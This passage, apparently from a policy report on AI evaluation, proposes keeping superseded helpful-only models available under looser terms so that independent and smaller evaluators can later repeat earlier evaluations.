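OpenAI's Daybreak tiers already partly follow this pattern, offering reduced refusals to more customers for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers could do the same for evaluators by keeping older helpful-only models available under looser terms. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable access to a superseded model helps independent researchers repeat earlier evaluations. Smaller evaluators that could not afford step 3 before release could then check the original findings a year later.
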